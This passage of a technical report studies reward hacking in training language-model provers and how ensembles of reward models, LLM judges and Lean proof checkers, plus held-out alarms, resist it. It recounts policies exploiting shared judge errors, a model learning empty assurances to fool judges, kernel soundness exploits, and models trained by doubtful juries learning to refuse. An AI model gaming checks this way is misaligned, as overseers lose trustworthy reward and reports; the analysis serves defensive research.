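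Ensembles picked better summaries when their members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues chose summaries with the largest reward models they tested, then used a still larger one to compare these with summaries from the starting policy. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not.

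Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score was worse overall than taking the mean or median, although it did slightly better with small reward models. This is only weak evidence against requiring all proof checkers to accept. A reward model often scores a good answer too low, and under the lowest-score rule one such mistake is enough to give the answer a low score. A finished proof checker seldom rejects a valid proof, except when it runs out of time or memory, so requiring unanimity does much less harm.

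Even the better ensembles had errors that all five members shared, and training exploited them. About 8% of the answers in a chatbot's preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models had seen few answers like these, and all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

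A general language model revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensemble. The language model had not seen those comparisons. A re-checker ported from the official kernel has a similar limitation as an auditor of that kernel.

### Judges from different model families

Some later work has tried to build ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two such methods. One shares a single network among all members except for the last layer, and the other adds a small set of trainable weights for each member. The second method resists reward hacking better, which fits the finding that ensembles protect less when their members share more.

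Researchers have also begun to use ready-made language models as judges. An ensemble can then combine models from different companies, which should make it more diverse than five seeds of one network. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it when a judge rated its answer correct. With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

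Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges (the model itself and three others from different families). The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Because they averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, one low probability could reduce the combined score considerably. If three judges give an answer a 99% chance of being right and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined score is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The model still found formulas that Rentschler and Roberts describe as acceptable to most of the judges. They don't claim that every judge accepted them, so requiring unanimity might have blocked some.

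Showing the judge some correct answers did help. When it could see the answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. The false statements that GasStationManager proposed planting in training sets would similarly give the developer a few cases where the right verdict is known.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of $J$ judges have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is the same as for

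$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake that the whole panel shares.

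In one test, five judges scored 32 attempts by a weak model at each of 120 problems with known answers. The attempts included a correct one for 44 of the problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score found a correct one for 12 of these 44, and choosing the attempt whose lowest score was highest found one for 13. A difference of one problem is too small to settle which rule is better.

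Disagreement between judges can still be useful. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that a plain average of judges did no better in training than the best single judge. When they gave confident judges more weight and dropped answers on which the judges disagreed strongly, the ensemble beat every single judge. This method can't remove an error that all the judges make. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Suppose judge $j$ gives answer $y$ the score $q(y) + e_j(y)$, its true quality plus an error. For any function $h$,

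$$q(y) + e_j(y) = \big[q(y) + h(y)\big] + \big[e_j(y) - h(y)\big].$$

The same scores could therefore come from different combinations of true quality and shared error, and only information from outside the panel can distinguish them. Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when several judges share a doubt, the model they train learns to refuse, even when the judges are combined into a jury.

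*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when an ensemble's average is close to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, the improvement from training is mostly real. Averaging brings the ensemble closer to the true reward only by cancelling errors that differ between members. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, adds that a reward model has to remain reliable on the answers that optimization favors, which may be very rare before training.

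The 2026 experiments still tested small models, with four billion parameters or fewer. But they show that the problem extends beyond the reward models of 2023, since it persists when the judges come from different companies.

### Images that fool several classifiers

Image classifiers are an older case, and a more extreme one because attackers can optimize each input directly. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried to make five classifiers give 100 photographs a particular wrong label, such as calling a dog a sea lion. They optimized the changes against either one classifier or four, then tested the images on a classifier they had not optimized against.

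| Classifier not used in the attack | Success after attacking one other classifier | Success after attacking the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

Random noise never produced the chosen label on any classifier. The attacks on four classifiers changed the images more than the attacks on one, but Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they allowed the attacks on one to make larger changes. When any wrong label counted as success, the attacks on four classifiers fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time. The images also worked against Clarifai, a commercial service whose classifier Liu and colleagues knew nothing about. When the attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, 76% of the images made using four classifiers misled Clarifai, compared with 57% of those made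 using one.

The three ResNets, which have similar designs, were easier to fool than VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each ResNet, the four classifiers under attack included the other two ResNets, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar classifier among the four. Five classifiers are too few to prove that similar design was the reason, and even the classifiers with different designs were trained on the same photographs.

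Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts similar results for proofs. An invalid proof that has passed four checkers is probably a hard case, so it is more likely than other invalid proofs to pass a fifth. If a checker that wasn't used in training accepts a proof, that is still good evidence that the proof is valid, but weaker evidence than the checker's ordinary error rate suggests.

Attacks improved over the following years. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), images optimized against four ordinary classifiers fooled defended classifiers 82% of the time on average. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate of over 98.6% for a later attack of this kind.

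### Weak defenses in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one. One of their ensembles combined three detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any of them flagged it, the same rule a checker ensemble uses. Fooling the classifier alone required changing an image by 0.11 on their scale. Fooling it and all three detectors required a change of 0.18, which a person still could not see.

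The detectors were not designed to work together, and many images that fooled one also fooled another. Of the images that He and colleagues made to fool the first detector, 96% also fooled the third, so adding the third would have stopped only 4% of them. Of the images made to fool the third detector, 21% also fooled the first. How much an added detector helps therefore depends on which one the attacker has already learned to fool.

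Another defense used up to 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, most of them specialists in telling some digits from others. Its designers assumed that no attacker could fool the specialists and the generalist at the same time. Warren He and colleagues fooled them all on every image they tried, with changes about 81% larger than an undefended classifier required. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defenses are too few to cover every kind of attack, but that many different ones can complement each other. That may be true, but 21 classifiers trained on the same images may differ less than one would expect from their number.

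### Why proof checkers are harder to fool

None of these success rates applies to proof checkers, because a checker's wrong verdicts are rare and isolated, while a learned model makes mistakes close to the inputs it gets right. The reward models above disagreed with people on almost three in ten ordinary pairs of summaries, and He and colleagues found an adversarial version of every digit they tried. Most of the programs in the Lean Kernel Arena accept none of its invalid proofs.

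Learned models also give graded scores, so an attacker can tell whether a small change helped. Suppose an exploit requires twenty correct choices, each between two options. If the score rises after every correct choice, the attacker needs at most 40 trials. An attacker who gets only a yes or no on the complete submission may have to try all $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations.

A yes-or-no verdict does not give complete protection, though. One defense that He and colleagues defeated rounded every pixel to black or white, so small changes usually had no effect and gave the optimizer no direction to follow. They ran the optimizer on a classifier without the rounding and checked at each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified. This attack succeeded on every image. A prover has no smooth copy of a Lean kernel to train against, but it may have learned the kernel's source code.

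Attacks on image classifiers are also much easier to combine. Liu and colleagues found that the direction in which an image must change to fool one classifier is almost perpendicular to the direction for another. A small step toward fooling the first therefore barely affects the second, so an attacker can add the steps together. Exploits of two proof checkers can rarely be combined this way, and the Collatz disproof worked only because its two bugs fitted together.

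Graded scores have another effect, which follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have different scores, training changes their relative probabilities to

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a hack scores 0.5 more than the best honest answer and the KL penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.05. Training then favours the hack by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A larger $\beta$ reduces this factor, which is why a KL penalty helped Coste and colleagues. With proof checkers, an exploit and an honest proof both score 1, so the optimal policy does not favour the exploit in this way.

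Small experiments also give different amounts of warning for the two kinds of judge. According to Afrin and Shihab's analysis, when errors are normally distributed, choosing the best of $K$ answers inflates the score roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 32 answers to a million only doubles the inflation, so a small experiment shows much of the problem. For a shared exploit with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per attempt, the same increase raises the chance of finding it from about 1 in 31 million to 1 in 1,000. A pilot run against several kernels would almost certainly find no exploit, even if a full-sized run had a serious chance of finding one.

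An exploit in a proof checker, when one turns up, does more damage than an exploit in a reward model. A chatbot that answers with too many lists may still be helpful, but a policy with a general proof of `False` can get any theorem accepted. But developers can usually fix a kernel bug within days and can prove that a checker follows its rules, while nobody knows how to do either for a reward model that scores summaries.

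### Which lessons still apply

The result about pretraining probably applies to proof checkers, because it concerns where errors come from and not how common they are. Reward models that shared a pretrained network resemble a kernel and its port. Those with separate pretraining resemble kernels by different authors who learned the rules from the same source. In both cases, separate development helped but left the errors from the common source. The nested-type bug that lean4lean copied and the proposition bug that nanoda shared fit this pattern, although two bugs are much weaker evidence than the experiments with reward models.

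Optimization also makes an ensemble's worst shared error matter more than its average accuracy. The reward models mostly scored ordinary answers sensibly, but the model trained against them still learned to exploit a shared error by writing lists. Proof checkers are right far more often, which should delay the discovery of such an exploit but doesn't rule it out.

The percentages themselves become relevant again if a developer adds a language model to the ensemble, for example to judge whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem. Such a judge is a learned model that makes graded judgments and many errors, and if a policy can influence the statement, it can optimize against that judge just as Rentschler and Roberts' model did. An ensemble of three kernels and one language model would then be roughly as hard to fool as the language model alone.

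## Building checkers that fail on different proofs

Suppose there are a million possible invalid submissions and two pairs of proof checkers. Each checker in the careless pair wrongly accepts 10,000 of the submissions, but no submission fools both. The checkers in the careful pair each wrongly accept only one submission, the same one. A careful checker is better on its own because it makes 10,000 times fewer errors. But the careless pair is better as an ensemble that rewards only what both checkers accept, because no invalid submission can earn a reward, however long a policy trains against it. If a policy trained against the careful pair finds the submission that fools both, it earns a reward every time it sends it.

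An ensemble should therefore have an empty shared set, or at least one that the policy can't reach. Making a checker more reliable helps only if it removes submissions from that set.

The Collatz disproof showed that checkers with different bugs can still accept the same invalid proof, because neither the official kernel nor the old nanoda fully checked every projection. An ensemble can prevent this if, for every rule of the logic, at least one checker enforces that rule everywhere in a submission. An invalid proof breaks at least one rule, so the checker that reliably enforces that rule will reject it. One checker can handle inductive types badly, for example, as long as another always handles them correctly. This condition does not catch misstated theorems, because a valid proof of the wrong statement breaks no rule.

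### N-variant systems

In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) tried to get disjoint failures by design when protecting servers from attack. Their method mechanically changes one program into several variants, so that no single input can compromise all of them with a given kind of attack. It does not depend on different programmers making different mistakes. John Knight, a coauthor, had already shown in an experiment with Leveson that separately written programs often fail together.

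In the simplest example, two variants of a server use separate regions of memory, so every address that is valid in one is invalid in the other. One component copies each incoming message to both variants, and a monitor compares what they do. Ordinary messages don't refer to memory addresses, so both variants respond the same way. An attack that uses a fixed address may work on one variant, but it causes an operating system error in the other, and the monitor stops the server before any reply goes out. The defense works even if the attacker knows exactly how both variants are built.

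The design has to satisfy two properties. Normal equivalence means that while all variants are working normally, they are in corresponding states, so legitimate users see one consistent server. Detection means that any input that compromises one variant makes some other variant raise an alarm. If $T_v(s_v, p)$ is the state that variant $v$ reaches from a normal state $s_v$ after input $p$, detection requires

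$$T_v(s_v, p) \in \text{Compromised} \;\Rightarrow\; T_w(s_w, p) \in \text{Alarm for some } w.$$

Cox and colleagues considered a full proof of normal equivalence infeasible for a real server, so they used a partial argument and some checks while the server runs instead. The guarantee also covers only the kind of attack the variants were designed for. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues extended the method to attacks that corrupt data by varying how the variants represent it. For example, one variant could store a number and the other its negative. If an attacker overwrote both with the same value, the variants would interpret it as different numbers, and the monitor would detect the difference.

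For proof checkers, normal equivalence means they all accept every valid proof. Detection means whenever one checker wrongly accepts a submission, another rejects it, so the shared set is empty.

Mechanical variation can't achieve this alone, because it preserves what a program does, including the checks it leaves out. Two such variants of the official kernel would both have skipped checking the argument in the Collatz disproof. The method is better suited to low-level faults, such as hash collisions. Both the Collatz disproof and the exploit of the faulty equality cache used hash collisions, so a variant with a different hash function would probably have stopped both proofs as written.

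Even so, a second hash function would not guarantee detection. Two hashes of fixed length amount to one longer hash of fixed length, and there are infinitely many expressions, so some pairs of expressions collide under both. If each hash has 32 bits, a random search needs roughly $2^{16}$ expressions (about 65,000) to find a collision in one of them, and roughly $2^{32}$ (about 4 billion) to find a collision in both. The second hash therefore rules out accidental collisions, but a determined attacker could still find one. To guarantee detection, a variant would have to compare two expressions in full whenever their hashes match, which takes more time.

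### Different algorithms and data

Ensembles usually get their variety from checkers written by different people, but how much this helps depends on which parts of the programs differ. Nanobruijn represents variables differently from its parent, nanoda, so using both should protect against a mistake in nanoda's handling of variables. But their identical results on the Arena's corner cases suggest that both programs still implement the same interpretation of the rules. The same is true of con-leche and its relatives, which are written in three languages. Changing the language or data structure replaces some copied code but doesn't correct a misinterpretation of the rules that the checkers share.

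A bug that Carneiro found while working on lean4lean shows that sharing a data structure can be dangerous. Lean stores a few facts with each expression to avoid recomputing them. One is how far the expression's unbound variables reach, for which Lean reserves 20 bits, so larger values overflow. The code tested for overflow, but the error function it called printed a message and continued with the value zero, which means there are no unbound variables. Carneiro calls this "the worst possible answer". A similar overflow affected formulas for universe levels. If a formula nested a variable about 17 million layers deep, Lean treated the formula as containing no variable. Carneiro showed that this would let someone prove that two different universe levels are equal, which is a soundness bug.

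Lean's developers fixed the bug after he reported it. The C++ kernel and lean4lean use the same data type for expressions, so running both would have been poor protection against it. A checker that reads the exported file into its own data structures would not have had this fault, but it would still rely on the exporter.

Adding a checker adds code, but it can't cause a false acceptance if every checker must accept the proof. The new checker becomes part of the trusted base only if the developer removes an older checker because of it, or passes on its output in place of the original proof. This happens more easily with translations than with ordinary re-checkers.

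### Checkers for a fragment of Lean

A simple way to avoid mistakes in the hardest parts of the logic is to leave them out of the checker. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean's export format contains enough information for an author mainly interested in inferring types and comparing expressions to omit the code that checks inductive type definitions.

A checker that uses such a definition without checking it has the kind of fault that combines most easily with other bugs. If it declines the proof instead, it can't wrongly accept it.

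Declining some proofs can help a checker avoid false acceptances. In Breitner's Arena table of 28 November 2026, a checker called mini rejects 76 of the 97 invalid proofs and declines the other 21, including all five with "nested" in their names. It therefore accepts no invalid proofs, while seven other checkers accept at least one of those five. But mini also declines 45 of the 150 valid tests, including Mathlib and the other eight tests that appear to be exports of real libraries and projects.

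A developer has to decide how to count a declined proof. Counting it as a rejection keeps the protection but, in mini's case, excludes nearly all real mathematics. Ignoring the checker whenever it declines lets an attacker easily bypass it, since adding one nested inductive type to a proof makes mini decline. Applying the checker to each declaration separately is not much safer. If it approves 9,999 declarations and declines one, that one may contain the proof of `False` on which all the others depend. A human reviewer can still use the results to decide where to look, which would be valuable for a proof with millions of lines.

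A checker designed to decline unsupported declarations can still accept invalid proofs if its code has bugs. According to Lean Kernel Arena, an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which is designed to decline any declaration outside the part of Lean it supports. It declines 11 invalid proofs as intended but accepts two others, one involving nested types and the other an undeclared universe.

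A small checker may help against both copied code and misreadings within the fragment it covers, because a person can read the whole checker or prove it correct. But it uses the same exporter as the other checkers and does not protect against misstated theorems.

### Translating the difficult parts

Mini would be more useful if someone could rewrite ordinary Lean proofs to fit its fragment. Breitner (2024), in *kernel extension*, similarly proposed moving most of the complexity of nested types out of the official kernel, leaving only what had to be there. His later project, lean-inductive-models, takes steps toward translating Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a kernel for a simpler theory could check.

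As in Isabelle and HOL Light, the translator works outside the kernel and must prove the induction rule for each type, so a mistake in the translator usually makes the kernel reject a good type rather than accept a bad one.

The translator can still leave something out, as the official kernel did when it simplified the nested type in the Collatz disproof. The ensemble has to check the original declaration as well, or make sure that the translation keeps everything in it. Code also has to confirm that the translated type has the same constructors as the original, and that code becomes part of the trusted base if the ensemble checks only the translation.

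The Arena includes a checker called ind-models, which is presumably this project. It rejects all 97 invalid proofs, including the one from the Collatz disproof, and accepts all 150 valid tests. It gives the same result as the official kernel on all 30 corner cases, including two on which both run out of time, and takes only 7% longer on Mathlib. This suggests it uses the official kernel for everything except inductive types. If so, it helps against copied code and misreadings in inductive types, where checkers most often fail together, but would share any fault in the rest of that kernel.

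### Translating the whole proof

A more ambitious method is to translate the entire proof into another system's logic. *Alpha Announcement* describes an early tool that did this by loading exported Lean proofs into Coq, now called Rocq. It turned Lean's propositions into `SProp`, a Coq type of propositions with built-in proof irrelevance, and Lean's inductive types into Coq's inductive types. One example run processed 10,245 entries (axioms, constants, inductive types and built-in declarations) without reporting an error.

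Coq (now called Rocq) has a kernel with separate code and authors, so this method should largely prevent copied faults. It also gives some protection if Lean's logic is inconsistent, because Coq might not allow the step that causes the contradiction. It protects less against misreadings, since whoever writes the translator has to understand Lean's rules, and Coq also has complicated code for inductive types. Stérin's search found seven proofs of `False` in Coq, so its kernel is not obviously more reliable than Lean's, but those proofs matter less if they have no counterpart that Lean accepts.

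The main risk with the translator is that it changes the theorem's meaning. If it turns a hard theorem into an easy one, Coq may correctly accept a proof of the easy one. Someone therefore has to confirm that the translated theorem means the same as the original. Comparator can't do this because it compares two Lean files.

A developer also has to read the tool's output carefully because, according to the announcement, the import reports success even when an error occurs, so that users can inspect everything up to the failure. This is sensible for debugging, but an automatic reward based on that result would count failed proofs as accepted.

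### Writing a declaration back to source

Another test converts an exported declaration back into ordinary Lean source and runs the elaborator on it again. Thomas described this test, which would have exposed the malformed type in the Collatz disproof.

The test helps against skipped checks in the kernels, whether they come from copied code or a shared misreading. The elaborator is generally a poor proof checker because it is large and was never meant to be part of the trusted base, but it can improve an ensemble if its mistakes differ from the kernels'. The test wouldn't catch the overflow bug if the elaborator used the same faulty data about expressions. It also can't detect a misstated theorem, since a wrong definition elaborates as easily as a right one.

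The new code is the printer that turns expressions back into source. If it omits an implicit argument that is wrong, the elaborator may fill in a correct one, and the faulty proof will pass. A printer that writes everything out avoids this but produces enormous files. The test also has to run in a fresh copy of Lean without the submitter's notation or metaprograms, or the submitter could control how Lean reads the source.

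Valid declarations may also fail the test, for example because the printed source is ambiguous or takes too long to elaborate. For a proof of an important theorem, people can inspect each failure by hand, so the test is an easy way to find suspicious declarations. An automatic pipeline has to either reject every declaration that fails or let some through.

### Verified checkers

The methods above make it less likely that all the checkers miss the same error. A verified checker has been mathematically proven never to accept a step that breaks the rules of the logic, so if the ensemble includes one, the checkers can't all miss an error of that kind.

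Candle, the checker that Kumar co-authored, is one of the most complete examples. It checks proofs in the logic of HOL Light, which is considerably simpler than Lean's. Its developers proved that every theorem it produces is true under the standard interpretation of that logic. They compiled it with CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, so the guarantee covers both the source and the machine code that runs. They still assume that the processor behaves as their model describes, that set theory is sound, and that the prover HOL4 checked their proof correctly. Candle can't check a Lean proof without a translation, so its guarantee doesn't cover most of the proofs in this report.

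Lean4lean is meant to provide a similar guarantee for Lean, but it did not yet do so when Carneiro published his account of the project. He had verified the main body of the checker, which rests on four functions. One decides whether two expressions are equal, two simplify expressions, and one infers types. He proved that when the equality function returns true, the two expressions are equal under Lean's rules, that simplifying an expression gives an equal expression, and that the inferred types are correct.

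This covers checking a single expression against a fixed set of earlier declarations. Carneiro had not yet verified the code that adds declarations, and he considers this the most important gap because nobody can use the kernel without that code. He also had not verified anything involving inductive types or projections. The nested-type bug that lean4lean shared with the official kernel was in this unverified part.

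Part of the theory is also unfinished. The checker's correctness proof needs some form of the claim that an expression can't have two different types. Carneiro published a proof of this claim in earlier work but later found an error in it, so the claim is a conjecture again. He still believes it and has other ways to argue that Lean's logic is sound, but verifying the checker depends on the claim.

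The project has been useful even though it is unfinished. Carneiro found the overflow bug because he could not prove a function correct, and then worked backwards to an exploit. The fix makes the program crash when the overflow occurs. That is safe in practice, but Lean's logic can't represent the crash, so his proof still relies on an assumption that is strictly false.

Lean4lean's similarity to the official kernel makes it less useful in an ensemble but more useful for verification. The two programs do the same things in the same order, so Carneiro hopes that a proof about lean4lean will be strong evidence about the C++ code. A checker with a completely different design would add more variety, but verifying it would provide less evidence about the kernel that everyone uses.

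Con-leche and con-ron had gone further by November 2026, since their correctness arguments cover all the proofs they accept, provided set theory is consistent. Users still rely on the definition of Lean's rules in those arguments, on the code that reads the export file, and on the compiler. Checking a correctness argument with a Lean kernel is also circular, because a bug in that kernel could hide a mistake in the argument. Using many checkers reduces this risk, and even slow ones are practical because the argument needs checking only once for each version. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept the Arena's 669 MB con-leche test, which presumably contains the argument for con-leche.

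### When one verified checker is worth more

Suppose that a determined search can defeat any one unverified checker with probability 50%, independently of the others, and that there is also a 5% chance of a common fault that defeats every unverified checker. Assume, pessimistically, that bugs in different checkers can always be combined. The probability that the search defeats $n$ unverified checkers is then

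$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5^n.$$

This probability is 29% for two checkers and 8% for five, and it never falls below 5% however many there are. A verified checker whose guarantee has a 2% chance of failing in practice is better than any number of unverified checkers. If its guarantee has a 10% chance of failing, five unverified checkers are better. These probabilities are invented, but in general a verified checker is worth more than a large ensemble when a gap in its guarantee is less likely than a fault common to all the other checkers.

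By late 2026, this comparison probably favoured con-leche for breaches of the logic. Several established checkers had shared faults within a few months, and the Arena shows how often newer ones fail together. A gap in con-leche's guarantee would most likely be in the definition of the rules, the file reader or the compiler, and a policy would have to find a way to exploit it. Lean4lean still has known gaps in its guarantee, so for now it counts mainly as another unverified checker.

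Unverified checkers remain useful alongside a verified one. If the verified checker's guarantee fails 2% of the time and five unverified checkers all fail together 8% of the time, then all six fail together 0.16% of the time, provided the two risks are independent. They are not fully independent, because all six checkers read the same exported file, so a second exporter might add more protection than a seventh checker.

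### The cost in valid proofs, time and upkeep

Rute thought a cautious checker could reject a few valid proofs, as long as it never accepted a wrong one. In an ensemble, however, these rejections add up. The Arena's 150 valid tests give an idea of how many valid proofs an ensemble would reject.

| Checker | Valid tests accepted | Rejected | Declined | Time on Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 150 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
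| ind-models | 150 | 0 | 0 | 36.0 min |
| nanoda | 148 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-leche | 144 | 0 | 6 | 17.0 min |
| lean4lean | 143 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | 116 | 1 | 33 | runs out of time |
| mini | 105 | 0 | 45 | declines |

An ensemble of the official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean would accept 137 of the 150 tests. Most of the 13 it would not accept are small tests of unusual features or performance, but three are among the nine tests that look like real libraries or projects. Con-leche declines one called cedar, and lean4lean rejects reachability and the 1.5 GB navier-stokes-euler. Without lean4lean, the ensemble would accept all of those nine except cedar.

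Some of lean4lean's rejections may come from a limit on computation. To guarantee that the program stops, Carneiro allows at most 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. This is enough for Mathlib, and he notes that users could be allowed to change the limit. Raising it for a large proof doesn't relax any rule of the logic, so it is much safer than changing the checker to accept a proof step it rejects as invalid.

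Running time matters less when checking a single important theorem. The Arena calculates its times from the number of instructions, and by that measure the four checkers need 107 minutes in total for Mathlib. On separate processors, they would finish in about 40 minutes, the time lean4lean takes alone. Adding nano-lean, the fastest checker in the table, would take another 63 seconds of processor time, about 3% of the official kernel's time. It makes no errors on the tests with a known answer. But fast checkers tend to use shortcuts such as caches, and the official kernel's equality cache was faulty.

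Checkers also need maintenance after they are built. The move to Lean 4 made every existing external checker useless, and each later change to the kernel may require changes in all the other checkers. The lean4lean paper refers to Lean 4.20.1, while the Arena was running Lean 4.35.0 in late November. When a verified checker changes, its developers also have to repair its correctness proof. An ensemble of ten checkers that nobody maintains will soon reject valid proofs, and its users will be tempted to ignore those rejections.

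Even checkers with no faults would sometimes disagree. Lean's rules allow some computations that never end, so every checker has to give up on some proofs, and two sound checkers may give up on different ones. Of the Arena's 30 corner cases, for which either answer is acceptable, con-leche accepts 19, nanoda 10 and the official kernel 9, but all three accept only six. According to Breitner's table, these cases rarely matter in practice, so the disagreements should have little effect on ordinary mathematics. Still, a rejection by one checker is weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

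The official kernel's development build of 14 November gives a different result from version 4.35.0 on nine of the 30 cases. It accepts eight that the released version either rejects or can't finish, and it rejects one that the released version accepts. All nine new results match con-leche's. If con-leche's guarantee holds, the eight new acceptances are safe, which is better support for a change than agreement among unverified checkers would be. But the development build and con-leche now have more in common, possibly including mistakes.

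Authors who want their checkers to agree can reduce this risk by making them reject doubtful cases. Starting to reject a kind of proof can only shrink a checker's $F_i$, while starting to accept one may enlarge it. The nanoda check that Bailey added in January 2026 was safe for this reason, even though he added it to match the official kernel. If users need the rejected proofs, the author of a verified checker can first prove that accepting them is safe.

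## Using several checkers during training

A developer who trains a prover against the official Lean kernel can use a second kernel, nanoda, in two ways. The developer can make it part of the reward, so that a proof earns reward only if both kernels accept it, or run it separately to flag proofs that have already earned reward but that nanoda rejects. A checker is held out if its verdicts never influence training or the choice of a model.

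### Reward or alarm

Suppose again that a policy gets an exploit past the official kernel once in a million attempts and past both kernels once in a billion, and that the run makes 102 million attempts. About 102 attempts will get past the official kernel. If nanoda is part of the reward, nearly all of these will earn no reward. If nanoda is only an alarm, they will all earn reward, but the first one will almost certainly set off the alarm. In both cases, there is about a one-in-ten chance that some attempt gets past both kernels and earns reward without an alarm.

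So far, the reward looks like the better place for nanoda. The developer can still log every disagreement between two kernels in the reward, so putting nanoda there loses little information about exploits that work against only one of them.

A checker held out of the reward can detect exploits that spread during training. If both kernels are in the reward, only an exploit that both accept can spread, so neither will detect it. If nanoda is held out, training doesn't favor exploits that nanoda accepts over those it rejects. Under Dymetman's formula, submissions that pass the reward's kernel keep their relative weights, so nanoda would still reject about 999 in every 1,000 exploits however common exploits became.

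| | Nanoda in the reward | Nanoda held out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit of the official kernel only | Earns nothing | Earns reward and sets off the alarm |
| Exploit of both kernels | Earns reward, no alarm | Earns reward, no alarm |
| Share of rewarded exploits that nanoda rejects | 0% | 99.9% |

When nanoda is held out of the reward, its rejection of a proof that the official kernel accepts is a useful warning only if somebody reacts quickly. The longer a policy is rewarded for fooling the official kernel, the more often it will produce one of the rare exploit variants that also fool nanoda. A developer with three checkers doesn't have to choose between adding a second checker to the reward and holding one out. Two can go in the reward, and the third can reveal exploits that fool both of them.

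Computing time is another reason to keep some checkers out of the reward. In the thread Rute started, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued that replaying a proof with everything it depends on suits high-profile results but not a training loop. The Arena's timings support him. Replaying Mathlib for each of 102 million attempts would take nanoda about 3,100 processor-years, and even nano-lean would need about 200. The obvious remedy is to trust the library and check only the new declarations, and lean4checker already has an option for this.

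The held-out checker can also raise an alarm by auditing only a sample of the rewarded proofs. If one in 1,000 rewarded proofs is an exploit that this checker rejects, auditing 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Proofs of very hard theorems should be sampled at a higher rate, because a larger fraction of them are exploits.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* used its axiom audit as a held-out check and never fed the results back into the search. When an unfinished proof contained the known `apply?` pattern, removing the pattern stopped the proof from compiling. The audit shows that a held-out check can find exploits, but it doesn't show how training would have responded, because the model was frozen.

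A language model can serve as the alarm instead of a kernel. In May 2025 GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's `apply?` proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both identified the faulty line, but both also rejected a valid proof of another problem because they had trouble following its chained tactics. Newer models would probably do better. Even a model that raises many false alarms could help people decide which proofs to inspect, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward.

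### How a held-out checker loses its status

If a developer trains a model to imitate only the proofs that both the official kernel and nanoda accept, the effect is nearly the same as if nanoda had been part of the reward. This is because imitating filtered proofs aims at the same filtered model as reinforcement learning does in Dymetman's ideal case.

Using a checker to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) also makes that checker less useful for evaluating the chosen model. For example, a developer might have 100 candidate models, of which 50 use no exploit, 49 use an exploit that nanoda rejects, and one uses an exploit that nanoda accepts. If the developer discards every model that nanoda catches, 51 remain and one of them cheats. This selection is worthwhile because it cuts the share of cheating models from 50% to about 2%, but nanoda can't detect the cheating model that is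 left. Nanoda accepting all of the chosen model's proofs adds no evidence that the model is honest, because every remaining model has already passed that check.

Stopping a run when the alarm goes off has a similar effect if the developer then starts again. Suppose 90% of runs learn an exploit that sets off the alarm, 9% learn no exploit, and 1% learn an exploit that the alarm misses. If the developer restarts with a new random seed until a run finishes without setting off the alarm, that run has a one in ten chance of having learned an exploit, even though only 1% of all runs learn one that the alarm misses. A developer who reports such a run should therefore also report how many earlier runs set off the alarm.

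Some of these decisions reveal more about the held-out checker than others. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most about 4.3 bits ($\log_2 20$), whereas filtering a million proofs can convey a million verdicts. Using a spare checker to choose a checkpoint may be a sensible compromise, but the final evaluation then needs a different checker.

### A scheme that uses both

A developer with five or so checkers could divide the work as follows.

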